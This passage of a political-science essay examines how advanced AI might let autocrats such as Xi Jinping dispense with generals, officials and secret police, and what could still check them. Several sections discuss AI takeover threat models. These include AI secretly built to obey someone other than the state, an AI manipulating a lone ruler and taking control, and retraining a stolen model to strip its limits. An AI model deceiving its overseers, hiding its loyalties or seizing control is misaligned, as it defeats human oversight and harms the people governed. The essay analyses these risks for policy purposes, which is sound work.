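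f > 1 - h - 5/25.

If the leader purges a fifth of his insiders, h is 0.2, and f only has to be above 0.6. Staying loyal is then less safe, so more insiders would be better off under another leader.

The same purges make acting against Xi more dangerous. An insider with a 0.7 chance of keeping a place under the next leader would gain 2.5 from a successful removal. If being caught means a loss of 100, as before, a risk of capture above 2.5% outweighs that gain. The risk is probably far higher in a party where anyone may be under investigation and could earn leniency by informing on a colleague. The purges may therefore deter insiders from discussing Xi's removal even as more of them come to want it.

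Open calls for Xi to leave come from outside the system. On 26 November Xue Jian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Tokyo, published a letter urging Xi not to take a fourth term and proposing that a committee replace him. Tatlow and Feng (2026) reported in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* that Xue argued the economy was suffering "multiple organ failure". They suggest that Chen Jining's fall may be connected with the coming congress, since Xi could be clearing away people and networks that might challenge him there, but they stress that nobody outside the leadership knows why Chen fell.

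IANS's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* (2026) summarises an analysis in The Diplomat, which suggests that Chen's reputation as a possible future leader may itself have unsettled Xi. Potential heirs to Stalin and Mao faced the same danger. If ambitious officials decide that looking like a successor is unsafe, the party will have no obvious candidate when Xi dies or falls ill. The lack of an obvious successor also protects him while he is alive, because colleagues who might want to replace him would first have to agree on someone else, and a fight over the succession could threaten the party's hold on power.

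## Could AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

Xi Jinping can remove any general he distrusts, but he then needs someone else to command the troops, and the replacement may become just as dangerous. Autocrats have long had this problem. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end it. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers while obeying one person. A ruler who took power with human help could then replace the people who helped him, including his closest allies.

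The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots that can do a soldier's job. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that this would take far more capable systems than existed then. A leader could openly demand AI that obeys only him, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. AI could also be built to appear to serve the state while secretly obeying someone else, which is as much a threat to a sitting autocrat as an opportunity.

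Most of their scenarios are about democracies, where courts, legislatures and voters can also constrain a leader. An autocrat mainly has to worry about his insiders. Whether AI would let him do without them depends on who could still bring him down by refusing to cooperate, and on what AI would have to do for him to survive that refusal.

### Soldiers and police

Security forces can bring a ruler down by turning on him or by standing aside while others do it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, such as to shoot protesters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that both possibilities limit how much a government can harm the population from which it recruits its troops. They expect automation to weaken both checks, but do not say it would remove them.

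A single officer's refusal to obey rarely brings down a ruler. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and China's Communist Party stayed in power. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell that December because the whole army stopped defending him. To be safe from a collapse like that, a ruler would need machines that could hold the capital and arrest a rebellious general without human crews. The machines would also have to obey him when the defence minister and the rest of the leadership gave them contrary orders.

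Whoever builds a military AI has to choose whom it will obey. Davidson and colleagues do not expect such systems to obey a leader unconditionally by default, since many people will want them to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience. The designers may never settle what a system should do when the law and the leader conflict, and an army may deploy it anyway during a war scare. An autocrat faces less criticism from courts and newspapers than an elected president does, but his colleagues have reason to object because their careers and perhaps their lives are at stake.

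Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. At that price a robot guard would be cheaper than a human one almost anywhere, but building robots that can do everything a soldier does would first require significant technical progress.

### Officials and taxpayers

Officials seldom overthrow a ruler, but they delay, reinterpret or leak his orders, or report success that never happened, as Chinese officials did with many of Xi's economic reforms. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a ruler would prefer AI to human officials because, if he can control it, it will not take bribes, build a following of its own or object on principle.

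To take away officials' power to obstruct, AI would have to gather the facts behind a decision and make sure the decision is carried out. Drafting documents would not be enough. A system that gets its harvest figures from frightened village officials will pass on any false numbers they enter. If satellites and sensors supplied the figures instead, a ruler might learn of a famine much sooner than Mao did. That could help him correct his mistakes, if he wanted to know about them.

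Taxpayers and workers have a different kind of power, because most governments depend on taxing what their people earn. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens. If machines did most of the work, a general strike would no longer threaten the government's revenue. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats such extreme economic concentration as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great damage.

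Oil money does not make a ruler safe from his own officers. Libya had been exporting oil for eight years when Qaddafi and other young officers overthrew its king in 1969. Revenue from AI would likewise reduce the leverage of taxpayers and workers, but officers would still command troops they could use against the ruler.

### The people who watch the elite

Rulers use secret police to find disloyal insiders, but the secret police can be disloyal too. The head of the KGB joined the plot against Khrushchev in 1964, and South Korea's intelligence chief shot President Park Chung-hee in 1979. An AI system could read officials' messages, track their movements and report directly to the ruler, without a police chief seeing the information first.

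An autocrat needs to watch only a few hundred senior insiders closely, and could always afford to. His difficulty was finding a watcher he could trust, so AI would help him most by removing the need for a human one. Accounts of digital surveillance usually stress its low cost instead. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, contrast it with East Germany, which by one estimate had a spy for every 66 citizens. CNAS (2020), an American think tank, adds that people who assume a program is watching them change their behaviour without any need for force.

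Even a trustworthy system would make mistakes, because plotters are rare and senior officials have innocent reasons to meet in private. Suppose 3 of 300 insiders are plotting, and the system flags 90% of plotters but also 5% of loyal officials. It will flag about three plotters and fifteen loyal officials. A ruler who purges everyone flagged will remove about five loyal officials for each plotter, and the survivors will notice that loyalty did not protect their colleagues.

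Surveillance can still prevent plots by making it dangerous to start one. In the earlier example, each insider gained 3 from a successful removal and lost 100 if caught, so a risk of capture above 3% was too high. If each approach to a colleague has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot, an insider can make 30 approaches before reaching that limit, but only three if the chance is 1%.

### AI in the removal model

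Besley and Kudamatsu did not discuss AI when they published their model in 2007, so what follows is an inference from it.

AI would lower b, the amount a leader loses by repressing the selectorate. In the worked example with s = 0.9, a bad leader loses 17 if insiders remove him, so he represses them only if b is less than 17.

| Cost of repressing the insiders (b) | Probability that a bad leader behaves well |
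|---|---|
| 17 or more | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

Cheaper repression doesn't change how the leader governs until b falls below 17. A regime could therefore automate its police for years with no effect on his rule, after which each further step would make him govern worse.

AI would also reduce the number of people whose loyalty the leader has to buy. In the example, each insider would accept 3 to let him stay. He cannot afford to pay twenty of them, so the threat of removal remains. If machines took over so much of their work that only four could still depose him, he could pay them 12 in total, and the probability of good behaviour would fall from 0.85 to 0.60. If only two could depose him, it would fall to 0.30.

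*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses Bueno de Mesquita's theory to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rely on a much smaller coalition. In that theory, leaders with smaller coalitions also provide fewer public goods.

Money from AI, like money from oil, could raise T, the value of belonging to the ruling group. If T doubled from 20 to 40, insiders would remove a failing leader only if s were above 0.875, rather than 0.75. This assumes the leader shares the money with them. If he keeps it, they have less reason to protect him.

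AI could raise or lower s, the security of the ruling group. Suppose automated police make a popular uprising almost impossible and obey whoever leads the party. Insiders could then replace the leader without fearing an uprising. If s rose from 0.6 to 0.9, a bad leader who had been free to misgovern would behave well with probability 0.85. Surveillance of the public could therefore make a leader more accountable to insiders, although surveillance of the insiders themselves makes him less accountable.

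If the police obey only the leader personally, removing him might leave the party with no police. That would lower s, and insiders would tolerate him for their own safety even if he never threatened them. Insiders therefore have a strong interest in whether the machines obey him personally or whoever holds his office.

Gilli and Li's version of the model gives less reason for hope about surveillance of the public. In it, weak insiders remove a bad leader only to prevent a revolt, so they have no reason to act if surveillance makes revolt impossible.

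### What digital surveillance has done so far

Most of the evidence is about the public. Frantz and colleagues combined experts' ratings of six practices, including censoring social media and shutting down the internet, into an index of digital repression covering 2000 to 2017. They found that protest became less likely after a dictatorship used these methods more. Such governments also tortured and imprisoned more people, so the new tools added to the old ones rather than replacing them.

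In Cambodia, thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in 2013. The government used force against them, blocked Facebook for a time and later set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though physical force may explain much of that decline.

The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weaker. Frantz and colleagues found a small link between digital repression and how long dictatorships last, but it was not statistically significant. They also wrote in Foreign Affairs, as Democracy Digest reports, that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but for nearly 25 years since then. Digital tools spread during that later period, but many fragile dictatorships had also fallen around the end of the Cold War, leaving the sturdier ones. AI surveillance was also rare for much of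 that later period.

Frantz and colleagues also report that coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%. These figures count only the end of whole regimes, so they exclude removals like Khrushchev's, in which the party stayed in power. They therefore don't show that insiders have lost their hold over leaders.

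Protesters sometimes win despite digital repression. CFR, an American think tank, gives Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as examples. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir could not control months of protests or his own generals, and the army removed him in April 2019.

The most careful study of AI itself, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), matched records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The researchers used the weather to test whether the software reduced unrest, because weather affects how many people protest but not what the police already own. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police had bought more of the software. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference.

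After buying the software, police agencies hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is early evidence of AI replacing some of the people a ruler depends on, although the replaced officers would have been among the least able to threaten him. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability has so far rested mainly on AI.

There is much less evidence about insiders. Frantz and colleagues mention research suggesting that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption so that the leadership can monitor local officials. That helps Beijing discipline a mayor, but it is weak evidence on whether AI could uncover a plot in the Politburo. A system that deterred such plots would also leave researchers little to study, because the plots would never happen.

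### Automation in 2026

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that states already use. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some of them for police to investigate. Russia's Sfera recognises faces in the Moscow metro, and Israel's Lavender identifies suspected militants as targets. The other three are American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Dutch welfare check.

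These systems select people for arrests and strikes, but humans still carry them out. No government has yet automated enough of its army or police to do without people. AI has improved quickly since Davidson and colleagues wrote, but much faster at office work than at physical work, so a ruler could probably replace clerks well before he could replace soldiers.

People can keep their jobs and still get out of the habit of refusing. Sania and colleagues found that staff who were supposed to check a system's output often failed to do so, which made human oversight meaningless, and that systems under the direct control of security and military bodies often escaped formal oversight. They chose six systems with enough public documentation in English, so the cases cannot show how common these failures are. But the cases suggest that counting the remaining soldiers and officials would overstate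 how many could be relied on to refuse.

### How much would a ruler have to automate?

A ruler might not need to automate much to survive a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they have won and hope that nobody contradicts them. Davidson concludes that control of a tenth of the military's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

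The same logic could protect a ruler already in office. Human guards may desert him once they expect him to fall, but machines could go on fighting, and everybody would know it. In the earlier example, an insider who stood to gain 20 from a successful removal and lose 80 from a failed one had to be 80% sure of success. If a robot guard raised the loss to 180 by making failure more deadly, he would have to be 90% sure.

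A ruler with robot guards would still need people to run the country. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes officers in Ghana who took power and later gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. He thinks powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. That would mean automating hospitals, ports and power stations as well as a few battalions, so a ruler could be safe from his generals long before he could withstand the rest of society refusing to cooperate.

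In the meantime, automation could strengthen some insiders. One of ten thousand police officers doing the same job can refuse without much effect, but if twenty engineers keep the surveillance system running, a handful of them might be able to stop it. A small group is cheaper to bribe, as the model implies, but it can also plot more easily. Recruiting everyone in a group of four takes only three approaches, which is just within the limit even if each approach has a 1% chance of exposing the plot.

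### Would insiders act first?

Insiders who can see that a leader will soon be able to do without them have a reason to remove him while they still can. Suppose they expect 60% of them to lose their places to automation. In the earlier calculation, an insider then gains from a removal if he has more than a 40% chance of keeping his place under the next leader, even if that leader governs no better. Insiders could therefore overthrow a leader for planning to buy such automation, even if he had done nothing wrong so far.

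But the next leader would inherit the same technology and be tempted to use it the same way. If he is just as likely to replace insiders with AI, an insider's chance of keeping his place is 0.4 under either leader, and he gains nothing by risking his life to remove the current one. Removal would help insiders only if they could also stop the successor from replacing them.

Insiders might also miss their chance to object, since automation gives a leader many innocent explanations for the small steps Svolik describes. Kulveit and colleagues list pressure to keep up with foreign armies and the promise of cheaper, more consistent administration as reasons to automate. Insiders would also have no fixed date, like the end of a president's last term, when they would all know it was time to object.

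Some of the process would be hard to hide, because robots need factories, budgets and maintenance crews, and generals usually have a say in what an army buys. A general can count how many of his battalions machines have replaced, but he may be unable to find out whose orders the machines would follow in a crisis, and a software update could change that overnight.

Insiders may not want to stop a leader from automating the army and police. Like the leader, they fear the public, and automated police would protect them too. Each may also expect to keep his own position while his rivals lose theirs. A leader could exploit this by automating the army first, with the support of the security police, and then automating the police.

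No autocrat has yet come close enough to full automation to test this. The closest parallel is probably a purge. Stalin's and Xi's purges show that insiders may do nothing even when their own positions are at risk.

### Could a ruler govern after death?

Death often ends the rule of leaders whom nobody dares to remove. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

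The second figure is small because most dictators lose power in some other way first. If AI protected them from those other dangers, ageing would matter far more. Suppose a ruler has an 8% chance each year of losing office for other reasons and a 2% chance of dying. He can expect to rule for 10 years, or 12.5 if he never died. If AI cut the first risk to 1%, he could expect about 33 years, or 100 if he never died. (Keeping the risk of death constant is a simplification, since it rises with age.)

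In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of any set of values or power structure. Advanced AI might remove this limit by speeding up medical research until people live much longer, or by preserving the ruler's mind or a close imitation of it. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI on his own personality and putting a copy in every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders intervened.

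Finnveden and colleagues describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could replace the people whose support a regime needs. This would remove the kind of rebellion that depends on those people. An AGI could learn a ruler's aims in enough detail to apply them to situations he never foresaw. Its owners could store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the data intact. If a working copy seemed to be drifting from its original aims, they could start a fresh copy and ask it whether the working copy had drifted, or have many copies vote.

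They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the argument solid on storing aims, but are less sure that anyone could build AI that would pursue those aims faithfully and keep doing so. They also assume that the institution has no serious military rival. Saddam Hussein's police and party could not save him from the American army. MacAskill thinks a single country could set up such a system at home, but that it would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could defend itself against other powers.

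Human heirs have often ignored what a dead ruler wanted. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state, and Juan Carlos helped turn Spain into a democracy. An AI that shared Franco's aims would not have done that. But Franco would have had to decide whom the AI should obey after his death. If he had given an heir control of it, the heir could have used it to take power while Franco was still alive, which is the crown-prince problem. If he had given control to nobody, he would have had to trust the AI to run Spain without anyone who could correct it.

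An AI trained to decide as a ruler would have decided could learn new facts and still be unable to give up a bad aim. Within a few years of Mao's death, the Chinese Communist Party had begun to dismantle the collective farms and reopen the economy to foreign trade, which it could do partly because Mao was no longer there to object. An AI trained to decide as Mao would have might have blocked these changes for as long as it controlled the army.

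## Who could still check a ruler who governs through AI?

A ruler who replaced his generals with machines would still need people to build, repair and power them, at least until machines could do that work too. Some of these people could cause him serious trouble. But to take over the insiders' role in Besley and Kudamatsu's model, they would need the ability to remove him, not just slow him down, and a reason to use it when he governs badly.

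### Engineers

Engineers who train and update a ruler's AI might be able to remove him, because they could change whom it obeys. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues suggest ways to prevent such tampering. Separate teams would handle different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of the finished system to tell whether anyone had altered it. These measures are meant to stop company executives and officials from seizing power, but they would also protect a dictator from his engineers. He would still have to trust the inspectors, so he might set rival teams to watch each other, as rulers have long done with their security services.

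Engineers live in the country and would benefit from better government, as insiders do in the model. But people who control a ruler's protection may have other priorities. In AD 193 the Roman emperor Pertinax tried to restore discipline among his bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard. They murdered him and auctioned the throne.

### Chips, electricity and foreign suppliers

A chipmaker can stop deliveries, but it cannot take back chips it has already sold, and those may work for years. An embargo would therefore slow the growth of a ruler's AI more than it would weaken the AI he already had. Governments also impose embargoes for their own reasons, not necessarily because a ruler governs badly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 mainly to hold back China's military.

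Cutting off electricity would work much faster. The nearest precedent is the strike by Iranian oil workers in the autumn of 1978, which deprived the shah's government of most of its export income and helped bring it down. The strikers wanted political change, which shows that workers who control a vital supply can respond to bad government. But the regime collapsed only in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral. An army of machines controlled by the shah might have fought on. A ruler could also give his data centres their own guarded power stations with very few staff.

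A foreign company that runs a ruler's AI on its own servers could switch it off overnight. Companies sometimes refuse governments. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, discusses how Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a demand from the US Defense Department in February 2026. But a government that is refused can look for another supplier, and an autocrat can also seize a company based in his own country.

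Foreign governments can go as far as overthrowing a ruler. France financed Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who made himself emperor of the Central African Republic, for years. In 1979, after his forces massacred schoolchildren, French troops overthrew him while he was abroad and reinstated the president he had deposed. France was responding to an atrocity, but it chose his successor to suit its own interests. A ruler who knows this history would probably accept a weaker AI system if he could run it at home instead of relying on a foreign one.

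### Could the AI take control of the ruler?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats are especially vulnerable to manipulation by their own AI. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he says that an AI able to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In an autocracy, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Autocrats have always risked being controlled by their subordinates, and Harari expects AI to pose the same risk. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, rulers control subordinates through fear and punishment, which do not work on software.

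A ruler who governs through AI could protect himself by keeping human advisers, or by using AI systems from several unconnected developers. Rome again offers a partial precedent. The emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26, and Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard from the capital. Sejanus fell five years later, and the ancient historian Josephus says that Tiberius's sister-in-law got a letter of warning to him.

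Harari gives a good reason to doubt that AI would make a ruler safe, but a ruler who loses power to a machine has not been held to account. The machine would not have taken power in response to a famine or a lost war, and insiders might find it even harder to remove than the ruler. They might not know it had taken over, because the ruler would still be giving speeches.

A ruler's fear of becoming a puppet could indirectly preserve a check on him. He may leave some of his forces under human officers, and he would then still depend on them.

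### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI could also check a ruler by refusing some of his orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that governments should use only AI agents designed to obey the law, or at least its most important parts, such as constitutional and criminal law. They use "AI agent" to mean a system that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves the person they work for. In one of their scenarios, a president secretly orders military AI agents to kill her election rival. Law-following agents would refuse, but these agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

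This would require three things:

- The law would have to impose duties on AI agents, which O'Keefe and colleagues think it could do without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this to Spanish law's treatment of entities without legal personality.
- Developers would have to make the systems refuse reliably, which current training methods cannot guarantee.
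- Someone would have to test the systems before the government could use them.

The proposal for law-following AI relies on democratically enacted laws and independent courts to interpret them. In an autocracy, the ruler writes the law. Franco's law of 1947 let him govern Spain for life, so a law-following army would have protected him until he died. Courts might not check the ruler either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that an AI could judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would decide. If the judges always side with the ruler, an AI that predicts their decisions accurately will judge his actions to be legal.

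An AI system that strictly follows the law could even remove a check that exists today, which is that officials sometimes act without authorisation. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened a crossing in Berlin without authorisation because he could no longer hold back the crowd. An AI system that strictly followed the law might have kept the crossing shut.

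The idea is more promising where the rules give insiders real powers. If the Chinese army's machines obeyed whomever the party's Central Committee elected as general secretary, insiders could replace a leader without losing the party's protection. A leader who wanted to escape this check would first have to change the rule, which would give his colleagues some warning. But Xi gave his colleagues five years' warning by abolishing the presidential term limit, and they did not stop him.

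### AI that refuses to help seize power

Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to refuse some requests even if they are legal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's behaviour, says Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and should refuse to take part even if Anthropic asks.

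The document says Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. In less flagrant cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude may value such checks even where the law does not require them, so it could refuse to help a ruler who had legalised his own dictatorship.

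This would restrain an autocrat only if the training worked and he used a model that still had these limits. He would have little reason to choose such a model. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that it does not govern the version supplied to the American military. If a ruler stole Claude, Askell and Carlsmith would want it to stop treating the people instructing it as legitimate. But he could retrain it, and Davidson and colleagues warn that any further training might produce a model that acts against its original rules.

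Even a model that kept to its limits could only obstruct a ruler. The constitution forbids Claude to help with a seizure of power but does not require it to prevent one. Claude might also refuse to help insiders remove him. Askell and Carlsmith list coups as examples of illegitimate acts and treat secrecy as a warning sign, so Claude might well have refused to help Brezhnev plot against Khrushchev in 1964.

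### Dividing control among several people

Davidson and colleagues also propose rules to stop any one person from commanding enough machines to take power. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a leader would need many officers to assemble a large force. Alternatively, the machines could act only on orders that several senior people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto those orders. The army would buy its AI from several independent developers and fit each weapon with an off-switch that did not rely on the AI's own judgment. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

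In the earlier worked example, a bad leader could afford to bribe five insiders but not six. If his machines needed approval from five other people, he could bribe them all, so a rule for sharing control would have to require approval from at least six. But each extra approval makes it easier for a few traitors to paralyse the army in a war, which gives even honest generals a reason to object.

A power to block orders would stop the leader from using the machines against his colleagues, but it would not remove him. Removing him would also require the machines to obey a new commander once the body entitled to choose one had voted.

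Davidson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for democracies, although they think many of the principles apply more widely. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. An autocrat may not need to remove them if he appoints the people whose approval he needs and can dismiss anyone who refuses. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will accept limits because none of them can be sure who will be in a position to seize power. A sitting autocrat already knows that he is. The autocrat's colleagues have more reason to want limits, since any of them could be his next victim.

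### Who controls military AI in China?

Xi has made the military use of AI a top priority, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). China's published position is that people must stay in charge of it. Only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the army. The South China Morning Post reported that scientists who built an experimental AI commander confined it to a laboratory. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed not to let AI control nuclear weapons, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

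The commission's own newspaper takes the same position. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. Articles that gave human commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim suggests that such articles may also defend officers' standing against algorithms and politicians. But the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises, so its articles cannot show what officers privately think.

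These statements concern whether a human or a machine decides, so a ruler who commands every machine himself would satisfy them. The commission's seven members could have shared control before the purges, but Lim thinks operational authority may now run mainly through Xi and his personal staff. The evidence also covers only the army, but a leader who feared his colleagues would care at least as much about the systems that watch them.

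Xi may want AI partly because he distrusts his officers. Lim cites an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which concluded that the leadership may be looking to AI to make up for weak and inexperienced commanders. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* likewise says continued corruption among senior officers could push the leadership towards AI-enabled command.

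This would leave Xi dependent on the people who write the army's reports. Lim points out that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI used to advise commanders would learn from those exaggerations. At the end of 2025 the commission issued rules against fabricated training results, so it knows officers falsify reports. Lim found no article in the army's newspaper that linked pressure from the purges to bad data for AI. Officers who falsify reports can ruin a ruler's plans, but they make his errors harder to correct.

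### Would insiders insist on shared control in time?

Insiders have the best chance of imposing shared control just after a ruler dies, when none of them dominates the others yet. Stalin's colleagues feared Beria, who took charge of the police when Stalin died in March 1953. They arrested him in June, had him shot in December and brought the security police back under the party's control. Later Soviet leaders removed rivals from office but did not have them killed.

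A ruler may not die while insiders can still take advantage of it. Suppose they have five years between recognising the danger of automation and becoming dispensable. At the turnover rates that Besley and Kudamatsu found, a successful autocracy would have about a 50% chance of changing its leader at least once in that time, but an unsuccessful one would have only about a 30% chance.

Chinese military researchers thought AI-enabled command was still a long way off, according to NBR. If they were right, China's elite may have time to insist on shared control, but Xi has already removed most of the generals who could have demanded it.
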